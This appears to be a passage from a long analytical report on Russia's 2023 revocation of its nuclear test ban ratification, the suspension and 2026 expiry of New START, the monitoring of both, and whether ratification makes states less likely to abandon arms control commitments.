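The 2023 law repealed Article 1 of the 2000 ratification law, the article that had ratified the treaty, according to the Kremlin (2023). It also changed the 2000 law's title from "On the Ratification of" the treaty to "On" the treaty, as TASS's *State Duma passes law on withdrawal of CTBT ratification* reports. The rest of the 2000 law remained in force, including its provisions on Russia's cooperation with the CTBTO and its International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that monitor for signs of nuclear explosions.

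Lavrov's letter to the secretary-general likewise withdrew only Russia's instrument of ratification. He confirmed that Russia remained a signatory and would keep taking part in the preparatory commission. The Foreign Ministry repeated this on 3 November and added that Russia kept all the rights and obligations of a signatory, according to Interfax's *Russia notifies UN of CTBT ratification withdrawal*. The ministry promised to continue Russia's moratorium on testing, but warned that Russia would test if the United States did. Putin had set the same condition in February, in the speech that suspended New START.

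Russia also had a practical reason to stay in the organisation: signatories receive data from the whole monitoring network. Russia hosts 32 of the network's 337 planned facilities. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Moves to Cancel Ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* argued in 2023 that the network might keep Russia from withdrawing completely, because doing so would limit its access to the data.

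Article I of the test ban treaty had never been in force for Russia or anyone else, but some press coverage suggested that the law ended a binding commitment. The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Revoking Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023) reported that under the law Moscow would "no longer be bound" by the test ban from 2 November. By contrast, Leonid Slutsky, who chaired the Duma's foreign affairs committee, said Russia would go on meeting "its obligations under the treaty", in a statement quoted by Meduza's *Putin signs law revoking Russia's ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023). Russia's one obligation connected with the treaty came from the general law of treaties.

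### Koplow's analysis

David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, set out the relevant law in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law* (2023), while the revocation was under way. He began with the treaty's withdrawal clause, in Article IX, which resembles New START's. He concluded that Russia was not using this clause and could not have used it, because the clause, like the rest of the treaty, does not operate until the treaty enters into force.

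Koplow also discussed Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force. A signatory can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join the treaty. This is often called "unsigning", and the United States did it with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court and with the Arms Trade Treaty. Russia had already ratified the CTBT, so it could not end the duty this way.

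For a state that has ratified, the duty to refrain from harmful acts lasts as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed". Koplow accepted that a state could perhaps argue undue delay for a treaty that had been waiting since 1996. But Russia instead complained about the American failure to ratify and about activity at the US test site in Nevada. Koplow therefore found that the Convention gave Russia no mechanism for "unratifying" the treaty. The argument from delay would also have fit poorly, because as Article 18 is worded, undue delay ends the duty but does not cancel the ratification.

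According to Koplow, states have rarely tolerated the withdrawal of a ratification before a treaty enters into force, but the UN secretary-general, as depositary, has occasionally allowed it without any authorisation in the Convention. He presumed that the same would happen with Russia, and the UN's notice of 8 November simply recorded the withdrawal. Because a depositary does not rule on whether an act is lawful, the notice is stronger evidence that the practice exists than that the law permits it. Kuramitsu notes that no state had previously withdrawn its ratification of the CTBT.

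Koplow finally asked what duty Russia still had after revoking its ratification. If Russia had also meant that it would never join the treaty, it would in effect have unsigned it and freed itself to test. He thought this unlikely, because Putin had spoken of matching the United States, which was still a signatory. Lavrov's letter considerably strengthens his conclusion, since in it Russia told the depositary that it remained a signatory. On this reading, Russia went from having the duty of a ratifying state to having that of a signatory, and both duties forbid it to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

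Whether that duty rules out a nuclear test depends on the treaty's object and purpose. Koplow points out that in 2016 China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed that a nuclear test would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose, and that the Security Council endorsed this in Resolution 2310. Russia would have to contradict its own statement to claim that a signatory may test, for instance by arguing that one small explosion would not defeat a worldwide ban.

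| | Before the revocation | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's status | Signed and ratified | Signed only |
| Article I ban on testing | Not in force | Not in force |
| Duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | Yes, unless entry into force is unduly delayed | Most likely yes, until Russia makes clear that it will not join |
| Power to block entry into force | Given up in 2000 | Regained |
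| Membership of the preparatory commission | Yes | Yes |
| Moratorium on testing | Voluntary, and conditional on US restraint | Voluntary, and conditional on US restraint |

Koplow concluded that the revocation most likely had "no practical legal effect". That is right about testing, but the revocation had two other consequences. First, the treaty again needs Russia's consent to enter into force. Before 2023, the other holdouts could have brought it into force by ratifying. Second, Russia can now free itself from its remaining duty more simply, by declaring that it will not join. The change may also have made that duty stricter, because a state that has only signed cannot plead undue delay in the treaty's entry into force, as a state that has ratified can. None of this mattered much in 2023, because eight other required ratifications were also missing.

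### Other legal readings

In a Lieber Institute commentary, the US Air Force lawyer Ted Richard equates "de-ratifying" the CTBT with withdrawing from it in the Vienna Convention's sense. JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute, disagrees. Much like Koplow, it argues that the revocation was not a withdrawal because the treaty had not entered into force. Koplow and JIIA have the stronger argument, because under the Convention only a party can withdraw from a treaty, and Russia had never become a party to the CTBT. Richard's label also fits poorly with Lavrov's assurance that Russia was still a signatory.

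The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because Richard too thought that the revocation changed "little in practical reality", since Russia had probably not been keeping to a zero-yield standard anyway. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium to that standard, and the State Department reported that Russia had probably carried out weapons-related tests at its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, between 1995 and 2018. These American assessments are cautious, and in 2020 the State Department said that it did not know how many such experiments, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019. If the suspicion is correct, Russia was conducting tests that the United States considered banned while its own ratification still stood, and no one had clear enough evidence to settle the matter.

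*Another blow to arms control*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, overstates Russia's remaining obligations, arguing that Russia remained a signatory and was "therefore bound to its terms". A signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry out each of the treaty's terms. For instance, the treaty provides for on-site inspections, but no state can demand one in Russia or anywhere else until the treaty enters into force.

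### Russia's case for parity

Russian officials justified the revocation at every stage as a way to restore parity with the United States. In its notice on the law, the Kremlin said that the United States had taken "the most destructive approach" of all the states that had not ratified, and that this had created an imbalance in the two countries' obligations. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, wrote that the law put Russia "on an equal footing" with the United States, according to TASS's *CTBT deratification puts Russia on par with US* (2023).

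If Koplow is right, there was little imbalance to correct. The United States already had a signatory's duty not to test, and Russia had a very similar duty as a state that had ratified. Koplow, writing in 2023, still counted the United States as bound, although the first Trump administration's refusal to seek ratification could be read as releasing it. That refusal was not a formal notice of the kind Washington gave when it unsigned other treaties.

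The revocation did give Russia the same status as the United States, and that may have been its purpose. JIIA quotes Nikolai Sokov, of the Vienna Centre for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, who called it "a strictly political step" and traced it to a feeling in Moscow that Russia had made too many concessions. The Foreign Ministry's statement supports this view. The ministry said that Russia could no longer keep up the old imbalance while the United States was pursuing a "profoundly hostile course" against it. Russia had lived with the imbalance for 23 years, so the deterioration in relations explains the timing much better than the Senate's 1999 vote does.

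JIIA and Richard also read the revocation as a warning to the governments arming Ukraine that Russia might test again. Russian officials talked up that danger themselves. On 10 October Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, claimed that the Americans were getting their Nevada site ready for a nuclear test, which Washington denied. Eight days later, within hours of the Duma's vote, the United States set off chemical explosives at the Nevada site in an experiment meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. The experiment did not breach the CTBT.

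It is hard to see what Russia gained from revoking its ratification. The Carnegie Endowment's *Russia's Withdrawal From the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Is an Own Goal* (2023) argued that the damage might outweigh any benefit to Moscow. For one thing, Russia could no longer criticize the United States for not ratifying the treaty.

### How other states responded

Western governments and the treaty's supporters protested before the law was final. On 19 October, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, called the Duma's decision "very disappointing and deeply regrettable." Volodin dismissed such criticism, saying that officials who complained should get their own countries, above all the United States, to ratify. In *Russia's Planned Withdrawal of Its CTBT Ratification*, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken (2023) called Russia's action "a significant step in the wrong direction" because it took the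 treaty further from entering into force. Volodin's reply applied to Blinken because the US position had also been preventing the treaty from entering into force since 1999.

Canada had ratified the treaty, which gave it a stronger footing. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia's decision to revoke its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban* (2023) asked Russia to reverse the decision and to respect the norm against testing in the meantime. The Friends of the CTBT (2023), a group of governments that promotes the treaty, expressed deep regret and pointed out that Russia had been the largest nuclear power to ratify. They urged Russia to reconsider but did not accuse it of breaking the law. On Koplow's reading, Russia committed no breach, so there was no ground for countermeasures like those that followed the New START suspension.

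### No treaty to leave

The test ban treaty had not entered into force when Russia revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023, although the revocation is often listed beside the New START suspension as a second treaty that Russia abandoned that year. No treaty in force barred Russia from conducting a nuclear test on that day or earlier, and Russia had no notice period to wait out and no inspectors to turn away. The 29 days therefore show how fast Russia can take back its consent to a pending treaty, but they are very weak evidence of how fast it would drop a burdensome obligation.

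Ratification also had little chance to restrain Russia, because its main legal effect is to make a treaty binding once enough states have joined, and the CTBT's requirement that 44 listed states ratify had prevented that since 1996. The case shows that Russia's parliament was no obstacle once the president wanted a ratification undone. If the CTBT had been in force, Russia would have had to withdraw under Article IX, citing extraordinary events, or breach the treaty openly. The events of 2023 do not show whether Putin would have done either.

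## What restraint outlasted the two exits

In February 2023 Russia promised to stay within New START's central limits, and in November it promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. It seems to have largely kept both promises, although other governments can confirm only part of this. Monitoring under New START collapsed first and the legal obligation ended three years later, but there was little visible change in the nuclear forces. Revoking ratification of the test ban had much less effect on monitoring, legal obligation or behaviour.

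### Russian warheads under the suspended treaty

In January 2024, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia would keep its pledge to stay at the treaty's levels unless "further destabilizing steps by Washington" made this meaningless (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024, *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*). Russia repeated the pledge in December 2024. But the U.S. State Department told Congress that Russia would not discuss American concerns about its compliance or supply information that might ease them.

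The State Department had to report to Congress every January on whether Russia was complying. It started from Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, which was one warhead below the limit. The Arms Control Association reported that for 2022, when inspections had stopped but Russia still sent data, the department judged that Russia was likely under the limit at the end of the year. Even with that data, the department could not determine that Russia had complied throughout the year.

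The State Department's conclusions became weaker after the data stopped. As of 1 July 2023 it had seen no significant activity above the central limits, but it warned that its confidence "will diminish over time", according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. For 2023 as a whole, it found that Russia "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit, though it could not verify this. For 2024 it had high confidence only that Russia had not exceeded the limit on a large scale. Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 for much of the year and might have exceeded it "by a small number" at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia had broken the limit.

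The change in wording does not show that Russia added warheads. The department based its doubt on how close Russia had been to the limit at its last declaration and on the loss of verification. A force one warhead below a ceiling can pass it through routine movements. For example, the count of deployed warheads falls when a crew unloads a submarine's missiles for long-term maintenance, and rises again when the submarine returns to service. Notifications used to let the United States follow such changes, although the department acknowledged that even full verification would have left some uncertainty about the exact number. The department put further findings in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also had intelligence pointing to an excess.

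The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank that regards New START as a failed agreement, called the phrase "a small number" "obvious gaslighting" if the United States could no longer monitor compliance. The criticism is partly fair, because the United States could not have counted a small excess precisely without inspections or data. But it still had satellites, and loading hundreds of extra warheads would probably have required visible work at many bases. The United States could therefore reasonably be confident that Russia had not loaded hundreds of extra warheads, yet remain unsure about a handful.

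The report for 2024, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, also found that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. President Trump later called the treaty "grossly violated", according to Fox News (2026). That fairly describes what happened to inspections and data exchange, but the published reports do not show a gross violation of the warhead limit.

Russia's restraint also covered only the weapons that New START counted. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that in 2023 Putin said Russia had deployed shorter-range nuclear weapons to Belarus. Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an autonomous underwater weapon, neither covered by the treaty. None of this breached the central limits, but it gave American officials a reason to think the limits were worth less.

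### Putin's offer and the treaty's expiry

In June 2023, Sullivan said the Biden administration was ready for talks on a replacement "without preconditions". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called his remarks "important and positive". Washington sent a written proposal in September, and in December the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected it as "completely inappropriate", citing NATO and the war in Ukraine. There were no negotiations on new limits for the next two years, though Russia said it was observing the old ones.

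Putin changed course on 22 September 2025, when he told his Security Council that Russia was prepared to keep to New START's "central quantitative limitations" for one year after the treaty expired, as TRT World's *Putin* reports. He said he expected the United States to do the same. The offer covered only the numerical limits, not the treaty's definitions or verification. Trump first called it a "good idea", but the United States had not formally replied by 4 February 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

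A promise to keep to existing numbers for a year probably would not have needed Senate approval. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that the president could make further arms reduction agreements only as treaties. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the executive branch may also pursue non-binding commitments, which may not need Senate action, and the promise could have taken that form.

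New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend the old one. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the next day that a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's build-up. China refused to join, saying its arsenal was not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia.

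New START's legal limits would have expired on the same day even without Russia's suspension, because the two governments had used the treaty's only extension in 2021. But the suspension deprived the United States of almost three years of data and notifications, and ended any prospect of resuming inspections in that time.

The suspension may still have made a replacement harder to negotiate. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, argued that a fully working treaty would have been a firmer basis for talks on what came next. Such a treaty would also have left Washington with a recent count of Russian warheads to measure any later increase against. But Russia blamed the war and American policy when it refused to talk in 2023, and both would have been obstacles even if inspections had continued.

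News reports described New START's expiry as the first time in more than half a century that no treaty had limited the two arsenals. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, has objected that SALT I, the first agreement limiting long-range missiles, also expired without a ratified successor. Lewis and Stein (2026), two arms control specialists, mention her objection in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, and Jeffrey Lewis answers that a separate treaty on missile defences was still in force during that gap. Either way, the United States and Russia had lived without legal limits on their long-range offensive weapons before.

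### The reported six-month understanding

On the day New START expired, Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators, in Abu Dhabi for talks on ending the war in Ukraine, had discussed an informal arrangement to observe the treaty's limits for at least six months. Peskov confirmed that they had discussed arms control but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. He said any extension could only be formal.

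American officials did not confirm an understanding either. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, another senior State Department official, said on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement," and added that the matter was "still in the President's hands". If the negotiators did reach a six-month understanding, it expired in early August. Kommersant marked that date by reporting that the two countries were not in dialogue. A source told the newspaper that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

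On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Duma that Russia's "moratorium" on exceeding the limits would remain for as long as the United States stayed within them. Russia made this commitment only in a speech, despite Peskov's insistence on formality. Lavrov said he had "reason to believe" that Washington was in no hurry to abandon the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026). Putin's offer had been for one year, to February 2027, and had asked for an American commitment, whereas Lavrov asked only that American forces stay below the ceiling.

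The United States made no matching promise. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that the country retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" it could use "if directed by the president". He also said that the end of New START ended an era of American "unilateral restraint".

### What the two sides have deployed since

Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly how many warheads either has deployed since February 2026. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, wrote in late September that there had been "no sign" of extra warheads or launchers on either side. DeCamp is the news editor of Antiwar.com, an advocacy outlet, and neither government has confirmed the claim.

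An absence of signs of a buildup would not prove much either. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that each side could add several hundred warheads to the missiles and bombers it already has, though it would take time. Lewis expects submarines to be among the first to get more warheads. A submarine could return to port and leave with more warheads on its missiles, and the other side might never find out. He also thinks the US Navy could reopen the launch tubes it disabled under New START. Russia had complained about those conversions.

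Without New START, the two sides also lack shared definitions, so each government decides for itself what it is promising to limit. Lewis and Stein give the example of the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that Moscow treats as intercontinental or intermediate-range, whichever suits it. Under the treaty, officials could have argued over whether the missile counted. Experts estimate that each side deploys about 1,700 strategic warheads, but that does not show that either has exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried.

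Russian officials have spent much of the year blaming Washington for the treaty's end. China joined them in a statement after Xi Jinping met Putin in May, Gulf Daily News reports. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said the treaty had lapsed because the United States wanted to be able to use its reserve nuclear capacity, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. In September Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday". On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization formally regretted that Putin's initiative had not been carried out, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). These are complaints that Washington did not accept Putin's offer, and they leave open what Russia will do when the year it covers ends.

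### Nuclear testing since the revocation

After the revocation Russia most likely still had a signatory's duty not to test, and it kept its conditional moratorium. It is less certain that Russia's stations in the International Monitoring System kept sending data. The Foreign Ministry's statement of 3 November 2023, as Interfax reported it, did not mention them. Russia's domestic law still provided for cooperation with the network, but that does not prove the stations sent data. In February 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the network could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. That suggests the network was still working well overall, though it does not show whether any particular Russian station was contributing.

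The moratorium came under pressure in late October 2025, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later Putin told his government to submit proposals on possibly resuming Russian tests. He said Russia had adhered to the treaty but would have to take "reciprocal measures" if the United States or another state tested, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). Russia had set the same condition in 2023, but the order to draw up proposals was new.

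On 6 February 2026 the United States, through DiNanno, accused China of having conducted nuclear explosive tests and of having prepared for some with yields "in the hundreds of tons". American officials said China had hidden a test by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China denied it. According to The Washington Times (2026), DiNanno also cited Russian violations of the test ban as grounds for American testing.

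The CTBTO could neither confirm nor rule out the accusation against China. Floyd said that on 22 June 2020 the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site. Both were far below the size at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, and the data alone could not establish the cause. On-site inspections might have settled the matter, but they cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

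The events behind this accusation happened more than three years before Russia's revocation. No state appears to have announced a nuclear explosion since November 2023, and neither the American claims nor Floyd's reply identifies one. This is good evidence that no one has conducted a large test, which the network would almost certainly have detected. It is much weaker evidence against explosions of a few tonnes, the kind American officials suspected Russia of conducting while its ratification was still in place.

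### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They issued a joint declaration, which Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) calls the "Declaration toward Peace". In it, they said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

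President Ronald Reagan first used the sentence about nuclear war in a 1984 speech, and the United States and the Soviet Union jointly adopted it in 1985. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that all three governments published similar versions of the declaration, so they agree at least on what it says.

The peace declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin contains no limits on weapons and no monitoring. According to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, it also gives no date or format for the dialogue and does not commit the three governments to a new treaty. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on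 nuclear war "positive" but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". China had refused three-way talks on reductions for years, so its participation is new and may matter later. For now, the declaration replaces none of New START's provisions, and a government could add several hundred warheads without contradicting the declaration.

| | New START, suspension to expiry | New START's limits after 5 February 2026 | Test ban since the revocation |
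|---|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | In force, in the American view; suspended, in Russia's | None | Most likely a signatory's duty not to test |
| Monitoring | Satellites and other national technical means; no inspections or treaty data | National technical means only, with no agreed definitions | Global network still operating; data from Russian stations unconfirmed; no on-site inspections |
| Behaviour | No large Russian excess in 2023 or 2024; possible small excess in 2024 | No public sign of a build-up on either side, but small increases could go unseen | No announced nuclear explosion; very small ones could go unseen |
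| Stated position | Russia promised to keep the limits; the United States kept them | Russia's promise depends on American restraint; the United States has made none | Russia would answer an American test; Trump has ordered testing "on an equal basis" |

### Why both sides held back

Both countries had practical reasons to stay near New START's limits. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, observed in 2023 that each had planned its nuclear modernisation assuming the other would stay within them. Breaking the limits would have upset plans that take decades to carry out. In February 2026 Gottemoeller warned the Senate that if both sides began loading more warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead while the United States also faced China's build-up. If she is right, Washington had good reason to keep to the limits. Her warning explains Russia's restraint less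 well, because it implies that Russia had an advantage it chose not to use.

Cost may explain some of this restraint. Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) reports that some analysts think Russia wants to avoid paying for an arms race while the war in Ukraine strains its budget. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States already faces a bill of more than $95 billion a year to operate and modernise its nuclear forces. But putting stored warheads on existing missiles should cost far less than building new missiles. So although cost is a good reason to avoid a long arms race, it doesn't explain well why neither side has visibly taken this cheap first step.

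Reciprocity fits Russia's statements best. Ryabkov, Putin and Lavrov all said that Russian restraint depended on American conduct, and Russia applied the same condition to nuclear tests. This arrangement needs no treaty, since each side can threaten to match what the other does. But each side must be able to see what the other does, and warheads inside missiles are hard to see. Russia's threat to respond is also largely untested, because the United States has not visibly exceeded the old limits or carried out a nuclear test.

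Legal habit, meaning that governments keep to a rule because they are used to treating it as binding, is the least supported explanation for the warhead numbers. New START's ceilings and inspections had the same legal status, as parts of one ratified treaty, so that status cannot explain why Russia observed the ceilings, at least roughly, but refused the inspections. The war can explain the difference, because Russia did not want American inspectors at its bases but gave up little by staying at 1,550 warheads. The treaty's expiry is also evidence against legal habit, since the legal obligation ended in February 2026 and neither side's forces visibly changed in the following nine months. However, nine months is a short time for forces that change slowly.

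The treaty was still useful when Lavrov promised restraint, because he could refer to limits that both governments had spent years applying and did not have to negotiate new ones. Governments also still use legal language about testing. DiNanno accused China, which has signed the CTBT but never ratified it, of violating "test ban commitments", and Putin defended Russia's record by saying that it had adhered to a treaty whose ratification it has revoked. Governments may talk this way only because it helps them criticise their rivals, but they still treat a nuclear test as something to deny or justify.

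An American decision to deploy more warheads would help show which of these explanations is right. If Russia then did the same, as Lavrov's condition implies, reciprocity would look like the main reason for its earlier restraint. If Russia stayed at about 1,550, the more likely reason would be cost, or Moscow's belief that extra warheads add little to its security.

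## Whether ratification makes exit less likely

Russia ratified New START's inspections and its warhead limit together, then refused the inspections while promising to keep the limit, so legal status can't explain why it treated them differently. Ratification could still make leaving harder on average. Lawyers and political scientists have suggested that it forces a government to go back to parliament before leaving, makes leaving more damaging to its reputation, and gives the other parties legal grounds to retaliate. They have also suggested that ratifying shows at the outset that a government is serious, and builds the treaty into domestic law and bureaucracy. The two Russian cases test some of these ideas much better than others.

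### Parliament as an obstacle

A Russian president who wants to leave a treaty that parliament ratified needs a new federal law. In February 2023 both chambers passed such a law in a single day, and that autumn nobody in either chamber voted against revoking ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. There is no sign that the requirement changed any of Putin's decisions.

A government that expects to lose a vote usually avoids holding it, so unanimous votes do not prove that a parliament is powerless. A better test is START II, a treaty on deeper cuts in long-range weapons that Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993. The Duma, where Yeltsin's opponents were strong, held it up until April 2000, after he had left office. A parliament like that might also have blocked an exit it disliked, but the Duma of 2023 had no comparable opposition.

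START II also shows that the terms a parliament attaches to ratification can make leaving easier. When the Duma approved the treaty, it listed an American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, among the events that would justify a Russian exit. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that Russia was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

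In the United States, joining a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but in practice a president can leave one without such a vote. According to Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway has argued that presidents will usually find it harder to withdraw alone from a congressional-executive agreement than from a treaty, even though the agreement needs only a simple majority in each house of Congress. Other scholars dispute her argument.

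### Reputation and the costly signal

A ratified treaty is a formal and public promise, so a state that breaks one should lose more credibility than a state that drops a pledge. Finke expects reputation to be great powers' main reason to comply with an AI agreement, assuming none can physically halt the others' development. Finke adds that reputation would matter more if states with advanced AI and states without it still gained from trading with each other.

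By February 2023 Russia had little reputation left to protect in Western capitals. It had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and Western governments had already imposed sanctions far more costly than anything they did over New START. China avoided criticising the New START suspension, and the Friends of the CTBT regretted the test ban decision without accusing Russia of breaking the law. Russian officials did try to make the exits look better, calling one a suspension and presenting the other as matching the United States. Concern for reputation probably affected how Russia left but did not prevent it from leaving.

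According to the signalling argument, a government reveals something about its intentions when it joins an agreement. In the political scientist Lisa Martin's version, which Nyarko sets out, persuading two-thirds of the Senate takes considerable effort. A president who does not mean to keep a promise has little reason to make that effort when an executive agreement is available. Other governments can therefore infer that a president who does make it is probably sincere. The contrast should be sharpest with agreements that Congress has authorised in advance by statute, because concluding another one requires no extra votes.

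Ratifying a treaty signals commitment only if ratification takes political effort and the government has a choice. Obama got New START through the Senate after more than 20 hearings and months of delay. Medvedev had to seek ratification because the 1995 law required him to submit arms control treaties to parliament, and parliament was unlikely to refuse him. Washington could therefore infer very little from Russia's ratification about whether Russia would stay.

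The test ban treaty is a better case for the signalling argument. Russia ratified it in 2000, soon after the US Senate had rejected it, which suggests that Russia was serious at the time. But Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, under the same president who had signed the ratification law. Even a sincere signal is evidence only of what a government intends when it joins, which can change later.

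### Laws, agencies and the right to retaliate

Treaties often come with budgets, offices and trained staff, and officials may keep doing their jobs while politicians quarrel. Russia kept sending New START notifications for six months after it closed all its sites to inspectors, perhaps partly out of this kind of routine. It stopped on the day the suspension law took effect, so the routine lasted only as long as the government allowed.

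Domestic law held up better for the test ban, where Russia repealed the article that had ratified the treaty but kept the provisions on cooperating with the monitoring network. Such cooperation doesn't require ratification, though. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but it also hosts monitoring stations and helps to pay for the treaty's organisation. Cooperation seems to depend on governments continuing to fund the work.

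The legal right to retaliate had little effect in 2023. American countermeasures failed to bring Russia back to New START, and Russia's revocation of its test ban ratification gave other states no clear breach to answer. The right also doesn't depend on a Senate vote. International law treats a binding executive agreement as a treaty, so the United States could have used the same countermeasures if New START had been an executive agreement. If the commitment is only a pledge, the injured government needs no legal justification to retaliate, because it can stop keeping its own side whenever it likes. Legal grounds are most useful to a government that wants to punish a violation while keeping the agreement in force.

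The ABM Treaty is a more encouraging example. In 1983 the United States discovered by satellite that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Washington called it a violation and made correcting it a condition for a new treaty on strategic arms. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The treaty gave the United States clear grounds for complaint, but the United States could also see the radar from space and offer something Moscow wanted. In 2023 Moscow seems to have mainly wanted less Western support for Ukraine, which Washington refused to offer in exchange.

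### New START after Crimea

Supporters of ratification can point out that New START inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, even though within weeks the other G8 members had suspended Russia from the group and NATO had halted practical cooperation with it. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 36 inspections a year between them, and they carried out 328 in the nine years or so before the pandemic, so they can hardly have skipped any because of Crimea. Both countries also met the treaty's central limits on time in 2018.

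Western governments ended the G8 and NATO's cooperation with Russia to punish it, but they did not want to give up inspections that let them count Russian warheads. These motives may explain the contrast, which seems to favour the ratified treaty because the G8 was an informal group and NATO's cooperation with Russia rested on political understandings.

Other ratified treaties fared worse in the same period. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile in violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which prohibited ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied the accusation. In March 2015 Russia stopped attending the consultative group of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE).

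New START had the same legal status in 2014 as in 2023, so that status cannot explain why the treaty got through the first crisis but not the second. By 2023 the United States was arming Ukraine, which was attacking Russian strategic bases. Ratification may have helped New START through the milder crisis of 2014, but both governments also had other good reasons to keep it going.

### Earlier exits compared

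According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and the two countries' other nuclear arms control treaties, apart from New START, had expired or never entered into force. So before 2023, only the United States had withdrawn from nuclear treaties in force between the two countries. The table adds two ratified treaties, one on observation flights and one on conventional forces, and three commitments that the United States never ratified.

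| Agreement | Legal form | How long it lasted | Who left | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Ratified | 1972 to 2002 | United States | Six months |
| INF Treaty | Ratified | 1988 to 2019 | United States; Russia suspended it in response | Six months |
| Open Skies Treaty | Ratified | From 2002; almost 19 years for the United States and almost 20 for Russia | United States in 2020, Russia in 2021 | Six months each |
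| CFE Treaty | Ratified | From 1992; 15 years until Russia suspended it, 31 until Russia withdrew | Russia | 150 days each time |
| SALT II | Signed, never ratified | 1979 to 1986 | United States | None required; six months passed between announcement and action |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Parallel non-binding pledges | From 1991 | Neither side has formally left | None required |
| Iran nuclear deal | Non-binding, in the American view | Almost three years, from 2015, until the American exit | United States in 2018; Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 | None |

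The four ratified treaties lasted longer than SALT II or the Iran deal. But the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which have the weakest legal form, have formally lasted longest. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad and from ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered with similar pledges eight days later. The two sides removed thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections. American officials have since accused Russia of never finishing its part, but the accusation is hard to settle without verification. The pledges may have lasted partly because nobody could prove that either side had broken them.

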